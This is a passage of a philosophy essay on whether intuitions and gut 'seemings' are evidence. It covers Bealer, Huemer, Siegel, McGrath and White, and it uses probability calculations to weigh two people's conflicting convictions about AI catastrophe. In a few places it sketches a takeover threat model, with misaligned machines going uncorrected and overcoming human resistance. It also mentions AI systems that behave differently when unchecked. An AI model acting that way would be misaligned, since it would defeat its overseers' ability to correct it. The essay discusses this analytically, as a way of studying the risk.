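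If the intuitions are instead reliable, Bealer says that whatever makes them reliable must also make our intuitions about evidence reliable. We have many intuitions that intuitions are evidence, so he concludes that they are evidence and that empiricism is false.

Casullo finds several gaps in this argument. Bealer offers no support for his claim that we have intuitions about the status of intuitions, and empiricists often report the opposite because intuition seems mysterious to them. Bealer also hasn't shown that starting-point intuitions are a priori. When someone recognises an observation as an observation, it may not seem to her that things could not be otherwise. Even if it did, that feeling of necessity would not reveal whether experience had shaped the intuition. Only an empirical study of how people form intuitions could settle that. The second half of the argument has a further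 gap, because someone could be good at telling observations from theories but bad at judging whether intuitions are evidence.

Another of Bealer's arguments begins with an absurd view he calls visualism, on which sight provides evidence but touch and hearing don't. He asks how empiricism, which excludes intuition, is any less arbitrary. An empiricist might answer that there are good grounds for rejecting intuition, as there are for rejecting tea-leaf reading. Bealer replies that tea-leaf reading fails three tests. One person's readings aren't consistent with each other, other people's readings don't corroborate them, and events don't confirm their predictions. Intuitions about simple cases in logic and mathematics do well on consistency and agreement. Events can hardly contradict them, because they imply almost nothing about what we will observe.

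But Bealer's procedure might also count too much as evidence. He describes a political leader whose pronouncements people treat as evidence, and who carefully avoids saying anything that observation could refute. Bealer would expose the leader by checking his reliability against a theory based on more basic sources, and he uses intuition to decide which sources are more basic. Casullo imagines followers to whom the leader intuitively seems as basic a source as their own eyes. They could follow Bealer's procedure and still believe the leader. They would be copying Bealer's defence, and he had dismissed the empiricist's defence because a visualist could copy it.

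A third argument concerns W. V. Quine's strict version of empiricism, which holds that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest formulation of the natural sciences. That formulation does not include words like "justified", so Quine's principle is unjustified by its own standard. The argument may well refute Quine's version, but Casullo points out that many empiricists now reject the narrow view of science on which it depends.

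Empiricists can also avoid the dispute by accepting that intuitions are evidence, as Hilary Kornblith does. He thinks that obvious examples of a thing trigger our intuitions about it, and that background knowledge shapes these intuitions in ways introspection can't detect. Casullo points out that Kornblith, too, needs empirical evidence for his theory. If Kornblith is right, though, an intuition is about as good a piece of evidence as the experience behind it.

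Bealer's arguments also don't apply to a more modest critic, who stops trusting a certain kind of intuition after observing how often it turns out wrong. She can still accept that some intuitions are evidence.

### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Bealer starts from the claim that philosophers ordinarily use intuitions as evidence. His main example is a driver who passes fields of what look like sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are white poodles, except for one real sheep that happens to be hidden among them. The driver's belief is true and justified, yet we find it obvious that he doesn't know there is a sheep there. Philosophers therefore rejected the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

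Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch all deny that the objection to the theory rests on an intuition. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that the evidence against the theory is the fact that the driver doesn't know, not a fact about what is going on in anyone's mind. He thinks we judge such cases with our ordinary ability to work out what would be true in imagined situations. Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), argues that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments, for example that the driver is right only by luck. Cappelen examined well-known philosophical texts and found little sign that their authors were appealing to a special mental state. According to a review of his *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), he thinks talk of intuitions serves no purpose once we look at how philosophers proceed.

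If they are right, Ruth can't defend her conviction by saying that philosophers rely on convictions like hers all the time. A rationalist can reply that arguments have to start somewhere. Deutsch's argument depends on the premise that a person who is right only by luck doesn't know. Someone may argue for that premise, but eventually we reach a claim that people accept because it seems right when they think about it. This reply is fairly convincing for the driver, but it helps Ruth much less, because people who predict what a new technology will do normally have other evidence to start from, such as records, experiments and the behaviour of earlier machines.

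### Mystery and checking

Critics have long complained that rational insight is mysterious. When someone sees a tomato, light travels from it to her eyes, but numbers and colours in general don't send out any signal. In *The rationalist's dilemma*, Morlock objects that BonJour never gives a substantial account of what rational insights are. BonJour replies that nobody has a satisfactory account of consciousness either, and we don't conclude that consciousness doesn't exist.

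The comparison helps him only in part. It shows that we can be entitled to believe in something we can't explain. But a rationalist also asks us to trust insights when deciding whether an opinion is true, and we don't use the mystery of consciousness for that. Our lack of an account of how insights could track the truth therefore matters more.

Chudnoff tries to supply part of such an account, on which intuition can make a person aware of abstract objects. Richard Manning calls this claim "plenty controversial", though he acknowledges that Chudnoff's book discusses most of his worries. Another commentary, *Chudnoff on the Awareness of Abstract Objects*, asks whether the link Chudnoff describes between a thinker and an abstract object, even if it exists, could ground knowledge.

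A related complaint is that we can't check insights against anything independent. BonJour answers that this is true of every basic source of belief. We correct one observation by making others, and we correct a memory by consulting other memories or by reading documents, which relies on sight. Bealer gives the example of a man who warms one hand, cools the other and puts both in the same water. The water feels cool to the warmed hand and warm to the cooled one, but we don't stop trusting touch altogether.

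Gottlob Frege's mistake about sets is a good example of how people correct rational insight by reasoning, without observation. Frege accepted the principle that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This seems obvious, but Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege gave up the principle because of this contradiction. Bealer says the principle still seems true to him, although he knows that it is false.

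This kind of correction was possible because the principle had consequences that anyone could work out and that clashed with other obvious claims. Paul can't refute Ruth this way, since neither a catastrophe nor a safe future involves a contradiction. Events would eventually correct one of them, but if Ruth is right, the correction would come too late to be useful.

Ruth and Paul's convictions also do badly on Bealer's three tests. They contradict each other, so neither corroborates the other, and nothing has yet confirmed either. A rationalist can exempt the intuition about red and green from being tested against events because it predicts nothing in particular, but can't exempt a forecast on those grounds.

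### From what is possible to what is likely

A rationalist could try to help Ruth in a different way. BonJour argues that whenever we infer something we haven't observed from something we have, we rely on a principle that the one supports the other. We don't observe that principle, so he thinks we need rational insight to justify it. A catastrophe is contingent, but the claim that a given body of evidence makes one likely might be necessarily true. Perhaps Ruth grasps by thought alone that everything she has read makes disaster probable.

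This works for simple cases. If someone draws one card at random from a full pack, we can see that the chance of a heart is a quarter, given that set-up. But Ruth's evidence consists of hundreds of half-remembered facts about engineering, business and politics, and she couldn't list the ones that influence her judgment. Bealer's confidence in intuition falls as questions become less elementary, and this one is far from elementary. Ruth would also have to think that Paul, who has read the same essays, is making the same sort of mistake as someone who denies that red excludes green. If she only thinks that he is weighing the evidence badly, she is claiming good judgment, which she would need a track record to support.

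Rational insight is more useful for general premises, such as the claim, found in many arguments about AI, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It says, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The claim is about what is possible, and Bealer lists intelligence and purpose among the concepts central to philosophy. If insight can contribute anything to the debate about AI, it should be able to do so here.

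Imagine a machine that is better than any human at science, planning and persuasion, and whose only final goal is for the world to contain as many buttons as possible. As with the driver and the poodles, there are two intuitions here, that such a machine is possible and that it would count as intelligent. Many people have both. It doesn't seem to them that the machine would have to discover that buttons are not worth so much trouble, or that it would have to care if it did.

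Some philosophers disagree because they think intelligence includes a sense of what is worth pursuing, which a being devoted to buttons would lack. Bealer usually handles such clashes by looking for two notions behind one word. Here "intelligence" might mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, or wisdom about which goals to have. The premise seems secure if intelligence means skill, but doubtful if it means wisdom. Skill is enough for the argument about danger, since a very skilful machine could be dangerous whether or not it was wise.

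It is harder to tell whether the button machine is possible or only free of obvious contradiction. Someone who knew no chemistry could describe water without hydrogen and see nothing wrong, though such water is impossible. There might likewise be a hidden connection between great skill and certain goals. Bealer thinks such surprises arise for concepts like water, where scientists have to discover the thing's nature, but not for most central concepts of philosophy. It seems plausible that skill at achieving goals holds no such surprises, but this is less clear for the particular kinds of intelligence that engineers can build.

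The step from the button machine to *almost any* goal is also large. BonJour holds that people can see directly that a general principle is true. Bealer gives more weight to intuitions about particular cases, so on his approach we would consider many different goals and look for the theory that best explains our verdicts. A few combinations of intelligence and goal fail. For example, a machine whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long if it succeeded. But the premise covers only "almost any" goal, so these exceptions don't refute it, and a rationalist can reasonably claim to know it by reflection.

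She knows only that such machines are possible. Bealer himself makes this distinction when he discusses blindsight. He says intuition is enough to show that blindsight could occur, but it took experiments to show that it does. Something possible can still be extremely improbable. A well-shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but the probability is about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

There are two problems with getting a probability out of the premise by arguing that most possible goals would be disastrous for us, so a machine's goals probably would be too. The argument needs some way of counting goals, and there are infinitely many. It also treats building a machine as if it were picking a goal at random, but engineers select training data and try to correct systems that behave badly. We have to study the systems to find out whether the engineers succeed.

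So to reach a probability of catastrophe by this route, we need at least four estimates that reflection can't supply: the probability that people build machines capable enough to be a threat, that some of those machines have goals that clash badly with human survival, that nobody notices and corrects the problem in time, and that the machines then overcome human resistance. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so we can multiply them.

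Suppose one person gives them as 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, for a result of about 23%, and another gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a result of about 0.2%. The figures are only illustrative, but both people could be certain that intelligence and goals can vary independently, and their results would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The premise does matter to someone who put the second of the four estimates at zero because she thought any highly intelligent machine must be kind. If she accepts the premise, she loses that reason for zero and has to base a new estimate on how people actually train machines.

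## The gold prospector: seemings produced by wishes and fears

Rational insight covers only what must or could be true, so a person with a gut conviction about what will happen has to rely on Huemer's principle. On that principle, the cause of the conviction doesn't matter, provided the person has no defeater for it. Many philosophers object that the cause sometimes matters a great deal.

In *The Mystery of Direct Perceptual Justification* (2005), Peter Markie imagines two people panning for gold. One has learned to recognise a gold nugget on sight. The other has no such skill but badly wants to find gold. A pebble in the pan seems to both of them to be gold, to the expert because of her training and to the novice because of his wish. The pebble is gold, so both are right. Yet according to Tucker, most epistemologists find it hard to accept that a seeming produced by a wish gives the novice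 even prima facie justification.

Philosophers call this kind of influence cognitive penetration, meaning that a person's prior beliefs, wishes or fears shape how things seem to her. *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (Siegel 2011) requires, for cognitive penetration in vision, that two people look at the same things, attend to the same parts of them, and still have different experiences because of what they think, want or feel. A cyclist who looks away from a dead squirrel doesn't qualify, because her disgust only affects where she looks. Cognitive penetration can also be useful. An X-ray may look different to a radiologist because of what she knows, and she learns more from it than other people would.

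Siegel's best-known example is less benign. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his face look angry to her when it otherwise would not. She then takes this look as further support for her belief. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he later repeats it to Jill. It would be silly for Jill to treat his report as much confirmation of the rumour.

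### What the objection is

Suppose the novice has no defeaters. Then, on Huemer's principle, he and the expert both have prima facie justification for believing that the pebble is gold. Smithies reads Huemer as holding that the strength of a seeming fixes the degree of justification. On that reading, if the pebble seems equally clearly gold to both, they are equally justified. The principle also implies that Jill gains justification for thinking that Jack is angry, although she began with an unfounded belief and has learned nothing about his mood. If the novice is worse placed than the expert, or if Jill has gained no justification, the principle is false.

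A defender might say that a seeming provides only a little justification and that the expert's training provides the rest. Siegel replies that seemings would then have to provide the same small amount for everyone. Someone who opens the fridge and sees the mustard would get only a little justification from seeing it, which is hard to believe. If the defender instead says that a seeming provides less justification when a wish or prejudice influences it, they have conceded the objection.

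Siegel doubts that her examples happen, although she doesn't think them far-fetched. How much beliefs and feelings affect vision is an open question. A depressed person who reports that everything looks grey may only believe that it does. But Huemer holds that his principle is true in every possible world, so even an imaginary counterexample would refute it.

### Looking for a hidden defeater

Defenders can first ask whether the novice has no defeater. McGrath (2013), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, thinks wishful thinkers often do have one. According to the psychological research he cites, people who want a claim to be true tend not to search their memories hard for evidence against it. The novice may know that plenty of yellow stones are worthless but not think of it. In that case he has a defeater stored in memory, and Huemer can agree that his belief is unjustified.

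Siegel describes a man, Albert, who may have a stranger kind of defeater. He resents Bea's good fortune and wishes she had some flaw. He wilfully misinterprets her past behaviour until he is convinced that she is an angry person, and he looks forward to seeing the anger in her face. At some level he may know that he would not see it without this preparation and that he had no good grounds for expecting it.

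But in another of Siegel's variants, Jill knows nothing of the kind. She jumps to the conclusion that Jack is angry, forgets that she ever thought so, and then sees anger in his face. It is hard to say what her defeater would be. Seeing what she already believed isn't enough, since we expect to find chairs in a classroom and still have good reason to believe they are there when we see them. A suspicion that her belief had caused the experience might be a defeater, but Jill has no such suspicion. Even that standard would sometimes be too strict, since someone may remember that certain trees looked different before she learned that they were eucalyptuses, and she can still trust her eyes when she recognises one.

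### Huemer on what the novice can know

Huemer accepts that the novice's belief can be justified. In a 2013 passage quoted in Chudnoff's review of Tucker's volume, he argues that if a person is unaware of what produced a seeming, its origin doesn't affect what it is rational for her to believe. The novice is unaware of the wish Markie describes, and knows only that the pebble looks like gold and that nothing suggests otherwise.

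According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer compares such a person to someone who is hallucinating because of something they did earlier, but doesn't know it. Suppose a man took a drug last night, has forgotten taking it, and now sees what looks like a cat on the chair. We may blame him for taking the drug, but it seems reasonable for him to believe that there is a cat. Similarly, the novice may be at fault for indulging his wish but still be reasonable in his belief about the pebble.

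Siegel considers a similar comparison with an accident. If a random zap to your brain made you see a red cube, you might well be justified in believing that the cube was there. But she points out that we hold people responsible for vanity, dogmatism and confusion, so an experience they produce is not much like one produced by a zap. The drug case weakens this reply, since the man is responsible for his hallucination too. McGrath thinks Huemer's principle is false, but one of his examples gives Huemer some support on this point. In it, someone turns himself into a brain in a vat, fed with experiences of a world that isn't there, and doesn't remember doing it. McGrath thinks this person is no less reasonable in his beliefs than someone who was put in a vat by somebody else.

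Siegel's stronger argument is that Jill's experience doesn't test her belief. We look at things partly to check our beliefs against the world, and Jill thinks she is doing this, but she is only checking her belief against itself. Huemer can reply that Jill can't tell the difference, because everything would seem the same to her if Jack really were angry and his expression caused her experience. This reply will satisfy people who already think that justification depends only on what a person has access to, but Siegel doesn't expect it to persuade anyone who is undecided.

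It also seems odd to tell Jill to suspend judgment when Jack looks angry to her and she has no reason to doubt her eyes. Tucker's distinction between being consistent and being justified, which he used against McGrath's argument for Huemer's principle, offers another explanation. Jill might be inconsistent if she doubted that Jack was angry and unjustified if she believed it. Tucker calls this an epistemic dead end. He compares it to the position of a man whose ultimate aim is to eat every rock he finds, and who is irrational whether he eats the next one or leaves it. Tucker does not claim that dead ends exist, but unless phenomenal conservatives can rule them out or give another reason to prefer their own explanation, the oddness of telling Jill to doubt does not establish their principle.

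### Tucker on knowledge and blame

Tucker admits that he sometimes shares the critics' reaction to some of the cases. He thinks the novice lacks something, but perhaps not justification. The novice may instead lack warrant, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Many philosophers say the same about the victim of a deceiving demon, who believes reasonably but knows nothing about the world around him.

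Markie answered with an example of two brains in vats. It seems to both that they are looking at gold, one because of something like an expert's training and the other because of a wish. Neither can know anything about gold, and neither forms beliefs about it reliably. Yet the wishful brain seems epistemically worse off, so a lack of warrant can't be the whole explanation.

Tucker then suggested that the wishful brain is to blame for its mistakes in a way the other brain is not. McGrath points out that the wishful brain might have tried its best to be objective, which would excuse it. He offers Tucker a better version, on which the belief is reasonable but the evidence for it was gathered badly. The distinction between reasoning well from evidence and gathering it well is plausible. A man who reads only newspapers that flatter his party may draw sensible conclusions from them, even though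 he chose them badly.

McGrath doesn't think this distinction defends the principle in every case, because the wish can do more than affect which evidence the novice has. The pebble may look yellowish to him, which is weak evidence of gold, and his wish may then make it look like gold. In that case he has reasoned badly, by drawing too strong a conclusion from his evidence.

Matthew Skene's proposal is similar to Tucker's. He says that we rightly criticise the person but wrongly extend the criticism to his belief. Tucker thinks we can't say that either proposal covers all the cases until we have a fuller theory of when people deserve criticism. In *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, he also argues that most rival theories face the same difficulty. If he is right, the novice gives us no reason to prefer those theories, though the difficulty would remain.

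### McGrath on inferring one seeming from another

McGrath calls the step from "looks yellowish" to "looks like gold" a quasi-inference. A step between seemings is a quasi-inference if the person would be drawing an inference were the seemings beliefs. If the novice's seemings were beliefs, he would be reasoning "this stone is yellowish, so it is gold", which is a bad inference. McGrath concludes that the stone's looking like gold gives the novice no justification for believing that it is gold.

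A good quasi-inference can pass justification on. Someone who has learned to recognise pine warblers may notice a bird's overall look, which makes it seem to her to be a pine warbler. Her training makes the first seeming good evidence for the second. Similarly, if two people see the same red sky and only one knows that it is evening, only that person has good reason to think it a sunset. McGrath therefore keeps a restricted version of Huemer's principle, in which a seeming justifies a belief by itself if the person has not quasi-inferred it from anything else. A quasi-inferred seeming can at best pass on justification.

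The restriction doesn't apply to what happens in the visual system without the person's involvement. When an object is shaded on its lower part, we tend to see it as bulging outwards, because our visual system treats light as coming from above. Someone who has never heard of this isn't drawing an inference, so it is still reasonable for her to believe it bulges.

McGrath admits that one kind of case remains difficult. Suppose a man could will himself to have an experience of gold and then erase his memory of having done so. The man has not inferred the experience from anything, so on McGrath's proposal he is justified in believing he sees gold. McGrath could treat this as a practical kind of quasi-inference, but then he would have to say the same about the man who put himself in a vat. McGrath leaves the question open.

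Chudnoff doubts that quasi-inference explains why the prospector's belief is unjustified. If we have to notice ourselves making a quasi-inference, he thinks we make hardly any, because the look of gold strikes us as simply given. If we don't notice, he sees no reason why it should affect what we are justified in believing. The second half of his argument assumes, as Huemer does, that hidden causes don't affect justification. McGrath can answer with the example of an employer who unconsciously infers from an applicant's accent that he is lazy. She feels that she has simply sized him up, but most of us would say that her belief is unjustified.

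### Siegel on irrational experiences

Most philosophers have thought that beliefs can be rational or irrational but experiences can't. Huemer relies on something like this assumption when he ends the regress of justification with a seeming. Siegel rejects it in her later book *The Rationality of Perception*. In *An epistemic puzzle*, a blog post about the book, she gives a version of the story in which Jill fears without good reason that Jack is angry, and the fear makes his neutral face look angry. She says this experience is itself irrational because it has an irrational source. It is unreasonable for Jill to let it strengthen her suspicion, even if doing so seems reasonable to her.

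As *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains Siegel's view, seeing an angry face normally gives some support to the belief that the person is angry, but Jill's experience gives her less from the start because an unfounded fear caused it. Siegel's view does not require Jill to have a defeater, so it can account for the case in which she has forgotten her earlier belief, which the search for defeaters could not.

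Siegel's view that an experience can be irrational threatens to restart the regress that Huemer wanted to stop, because we can then ask whether a person's experience is rational before she relies on it. Siegel could limit this problem by saying, with McGrath, that the question arises only for experiences with a certain kind of history. In the comments on another post, *(Ir)rational perception*, she grants that there are other explanations of what is wrong with Jill's experience. Jack Lyons, for example, thinks the problem is unreliability. But Markie's two brains in vats are a difficulty for Lyons as well, because they are equally unreliable and only one seems badly at fault.

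### When the novice finds out

Suppose a friend tells the novice that he sees gold in every pan when his rent is due and none when he has just been paid. The novice now has an undercutting defeater, and Huemer can agree with McGrath and Siegel that he should stop relying on the look of the pebble. They disagree about how far that look justified his belief before the friend spoke. McGrath and Siegel think it gave him little or no justification even then.

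Learning where a seeming came from does not always defeat it. If the expert discovers that a pebble looks like gold to her because of her training, she has more reason to trust how it looks. According to Hernandez, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Seemings*, Huemer also holds that a person may know which mental state caused a seeming, not know whether that state is a reliable guide, and still be justified. This matters little for wishes, since nearly every adult knows that wanting a stone to be gold is no guide to whether it is.

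The seeming may also persist after the person has good reason to distrust it. Hernandez describes experiments by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), who gave people information about whether firefighters who took risks were more successful, then told them it was false. The participants went on predicting as though it were true. Hernandez counts this against Huemer. But Huemer's principle is about what people have reason to believe, and he can say that these participants had a defeater and failed to act on it. The experiments do suggest that people can't count on a seeming to fade after learning that its source was bad.

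We want an account of justification to guide the novice and to distinguish good ways of reaching a belief from bad ones. If nobody tells him about his wish, it can't do both. He reached his belief in a bad way, but he can't follow the advice "ignore this seeming if a wish caused it" when he doesn't know whether one did. Huemer gives priority to guidance, while McGrath and Siegel give priority to distinguishing good ways from bad. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer adds that any reason to doubt a seeming must itself come from other seemings. If the novice's wish also makes him seem to himself an impartial judge of minerals, he may never come across a reason to doubt.

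Most adults are somewhere in between, like the woman below the dam who wondered whether fear had affected how things looked to her. They know that wishes and fears can affect how things seem, but not whether this has happened in a given case. That general knowledge can't defeat every seeming, or the woman among the eucalyptuses would have to stop trusting her eyes. The possibility is more worrying when the person has a strong wish or fear about the thing she is judging and no independent way to check.

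Gut convictions about large dangers often meet both conditions. They also come from thinking, and McGrath presumes that our beliefs regularly affect how things seem in such cases, so the doubts about vision matter less here. Someone who dreads what AI might do may find a catastrophe likely because she dreads it. Someone who wants life to go on as usual may find a catastrophe impossible because he wants this. If either of them learns that the dread or the wish produced the conviction, the conviction is defeated. If neither knows, then on Huemer's view each has some justification, while on McGrath's and Siegel's views the feeling gives neither of them any worthwhile support. We can't tell from the stories of Ruth and Paul whether dread or a wish has shaped how things seem to either of them.

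A conviction that involves fear can still be well founded, since people sometimes have good reasons to be afraid. In one version of Siegel's story, Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she is justified in believing that he is angry. Because of this belief, his face would look angry to her whatever his expression was. The note gives her a good reason to believe that he is angry, and his face adds nothing to it.

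## How far a seeming can move a probability

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Jack's face is certain to look angry to Jill whether or not he is angry, so the ratio is one. Seeing him therefore adds nothing to the evidence of his angry note and should not change her confidence.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 5% that some danger is real, and then has a strong feeling that it is. Suppose people in her position have this feeling 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is three. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, and the feeling would occur in 30 of those. It would also occur in 190 of the 950 situations without danger. The danger would therefore be real in 30 of the 220 situations where the feeling occurs,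 so her credence should rise to about 13.6%.

The sum is quicker with odds. A credence of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is 3 chances in 22, or 13.6% again. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalisation, and Bayesians hold that it is the rational way to update.

If the feeling occurred, say, 20% of the time whether or not the danger was real, it would occur in 10 of the 50 dangerous situations and 190 of the 950 safe ones. The danger would be real in 10 of those 200 cases, or 5%, so her credence would not change. A sense that the danger is absurd might have a likelihood ratio of a third, which would lower her credence from 5% to about 1.7%. To get from 5% to more than 50%, she would need a ratio above 19.

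The strength of the feeling is not an input to the calculation, and it matters only if strong feelings accompany real dangers more reliably than weak ones do.

### What could connect a feeling with a future event

If a woman is more likely to worry about a dam today if it will burst next year, something earlier must cause both the worry and the burst. The burst can't cause a feeling that comes before it. Her worry won't break the dam either, although feelings sometimes help to cause what they predict, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money.

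A crack in the dam might connect her feeling that it will burst to the actual danger. The crack weakens the dam and also lets water through to the path where she walks her dog. She may have registered that the path is wetter than it used to be without ever thinking about it. Her feeling is then more probable if the dam is going to burst than if it isn't, because the crack contributes to both the feeling and the burst. An anxious temperament contributes only to the feeling, so the more of the feeling it explains, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to one.

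Tooley's worry about double counting applies here too. If she has already raised her credence because of the wet path, a feeling that comes from the path gives her no reason to raise it again.

For Ruth's conviction to be evidence, there must also be a common cause, some feature of the present that both makes a catastrophe more likely and has influenced how she feels. It might be how companies behave when a safety test could delay a product, or how existing AI systems behave when nobody is checking them. Paul's sense that the idea is absurd might similarly come from having watched engineers fix one fault after another. Neither has to be able to name the feature, but anyone who treats a feeling about the future as evidence must accept that one exists.

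### White's argument about deception

In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), Roger White used conditionalisation to argue against Pryor's dogmatism about perception. The argument also threatens Huemer's broader principle, at least if a seeming is supposed to justify a belief without support from the person's other beliefs.

Let E be the claim that it looks to you as if you have a hand in front of you, H the claim that the object in front of you is a hand, and F the claim that it is a perfect plastic fake. P(F | E) is the probability of F given E.

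1. If the object were a perfect fake, it would certainly look like a hand. Before looking, you weren't certain that you would see something that looks like a hand. So E is more probable given F than it was overall, and learning E raises the probability of F. In symbols, P(F | E) = P(F) / P(E), which is greater than P(F) because P(E) is less than one.
2. If the probability that it is a fake goes up, the probability that it isn't a fake goes down.
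3. A hand is not a fake, so it can't be more probable that the object is a hand than that it is not a fake.

Together, these give P(H | E) ≤ P(not-F | E) < P(not-F). However clearly you see the hand, you should be less confident after looking that it is a hand than you were before looking that it was not a fake.

In one of White's examples, someone draws one of three cards at random while you are asleep and carries out the instruction on it. One instruction is to replace your hands with fakes, another is to leave them alone, and the third is to cut them off and leave the stumps. You wake up, lift your arm and see what looks like a hand. This rules out the stumps and leaves the other two cards equally likely, so the probability that you don't have fake hands falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The experience gives you some reason to believe that you have a real hand, because the probability of that rises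 from 1/3 to 1/2. But it stays below the original 2/3 probability that your hands weren't fake, and the experience gives you no reason to think that you aren't deceived.

White concludes that your confidence that you are not deceived has to come from somewhere else. This is a practical problem for gut convictions, though hardly for hands, since we have plenty of background knowledge about how rare perfect fakes are. The woman below the dam has to consider the possibility that the dam is sound but her nerves will make her feel sure it is going to burst. If so, she will have the feeling, just as a perfect fake will look like a hand. Suppose she gave this possibility 30% before she thought about the dam. Then conditionalising on the feeling, however vivid, cannot raise her credence in a burst to 70%. To get that high, she would first need some other reason to think that her nerves are not responsible,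 such as having lived calmly next to a chemical works for years.

### Replies to White

Some philosophers reply by changing the rules of probability. Pryor has proposed a measure on which a person who knows nothing about fakes can have little confidence either that the object is a fake or that it isn't. David Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, get a similar result from intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that either a claim or its negation must be true. Martin Smith explains in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* that the result that causes trouble for Pryor holds in classical probability theory but not in the intuitionistic version. The second step of White's argument then fails, because the probability that the object is a fake and the probability that it isn't can both rise. This is a considerable change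 to make in order to defend trust in perception, but its defenders say that classical probability theory also has other difficulties with people who have no evidence either way.

In an earlier paper, Brian Weatherson represented a person's state of mind by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. When new evidence comes in, she discards some functions and conditionalises the rest. Seeing a hand might lead her to discard the functions on which fake hands are common, leaving her confident that this one is real. Peter Kung keeps the usual mathematics but denies that evidence must raise a claim's probability to support it.

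Nicholas Silins thinks White's result is harmless. Whenever you are justified in believing that you see a hand, you are also justified in believing that you exist, but your existence isn't your reason for believing in the hand. Similarly, you might always need justification for thinking that the hand is not a fake without your belief in the hand resting on it. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, finds this unconvincing. By White's inequality, your prior confidence that the hand is not a fake limits how confident you can be that it is a hand. The natural explanation is that your confidence in the hand rests on your confidence that it is not a fake.

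Moretti has a different reply. White's calculation starts from your belief that it *looks* to you as if there is a hand, and a fake would make that belief true. But your visual experience presents a hand, not how things look to you, and an object can't be both a hand and a fake. So Moretti thinks the experience by itself can support the claim that there is a hand, and therefore no fake, even though the belief about the experience supports the claim that there is a fake. In his view, the rules for updating on beliefs do not apply to the step from an experience to a belief.

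These replies are meant to show that a seeming *can* justify a belief on its own. None of them gives a figure for how much justification a particular seeming provides, so the woman below the dam could accept any of them and still not know whether to change her credence by a little or a lot.

### The two sticks

Lasonen-Aarnio and John Hawthorne have expanded the criticism in her handout into a long paper, also called *Not So Phenomenal!*. They mainly attack the stronger version of Huemer's view, on which a seeming justifies outright belief in a claim if nothing defeats it. They take this to require that the claim become more than 50% probable. They object that how much a seeming should move us depends on its content, and that phenomenal conservatives allow for this only when there is a defeater.

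In their main example, someone shows you two sticks. You look carefully, and they seem to be exactly the same length. It is much easier for two sticks to be nearly the same length than exactly the same, and unless your eyesight is perfect, two nearly equal sticks will sometimes seem exactly equal. The paper gives the following probabilities:

- There is a 50% chance that your ability to compare lengths is perfect.
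- The chance that the sticks match exactly is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that they are close but don't match is 1 in 100.
- If your ability is imperfect, close sticks seem to match 10% of the time, and sticks that really match seem to do so 90% of the time.
- If your ability is perfect, matching sticks always seem to match and close ones never do.
- Sticks that aren't even close never seem to match.

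In a hypothetical set of 10 million pairs of sticks, about 100,000 pairs are close in length and 100 match exactly. People with imperfect ability look at half of each group, and 5,000 of the close pairs and 45 of the matching pairs seem to them to match. People with perfect ability look at the other half, and only the 50 matching pairs seem to them to match. In total, 5,095 pairs seem to match, of which 95 do. So when two sticks seem to you to be exactly the same length, the probability that they are is about 2%.

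The seeming in this example is very good evidence. With these figures, the sticks are about 1,900 times more likely to seem to match if they do match than if they don't, compared with the ratio of three we assumed for the woman's feeling about danger. The probability stays low because exact matches are so rare. People often forget to allow for how common something is, an error known as the base rate fallacy.

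A phenomenal conservative might reply that we all know our eyes are limited, and that this knowledge is a defeater. But the probabilities in the example are supposed to be reasonable before you have any evidence, so they can't depend on anything you have learned about eyesight. If the defender says that the low starting probability is itself the defeater, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio answer that the principle then becomes trivial, since it amounts to the claim that seemings make their contents probable except when they don't. A better reply may be that we have little idea what it is reasonable to expect before having any evidence. Weatherson's model allows for this, since a person without evidence starts with every coherent probability function. But to conclude that the sticks probably match, she would have to discard every function on which nearly equal sticks quite often seem equal, and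 it is strange that just looking at two sticks should make her do that.

Someone might also say that sticks only ever seem *roughly* equal, so the paper includes a case about a painting that seems to you the most beautiful in the world. Suppose there are 100,000 paintings, and the most beautiful one would seem so to you with a probability of 99.9%, and any other with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that you are looking at the most beautiful painting is still just under 1%.

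Detail causes a similar problem. Suppose an object seems red and round, and given this seeming it is 60% likely to be red and, independently, 60% likely to be round. Then it is only 36% likely to be both. The same applies when a person's gut conviction takes the form of a detailed story about how a disaster will unfold. If the story has five independent details, each would have to be about 87% probable, given her feeling, for the whole story to be more likely than not. The story may strike her as forcefully as the bare thought that something will go badly wrong, but it can't deserve more confidence and will nearly always deserve less.

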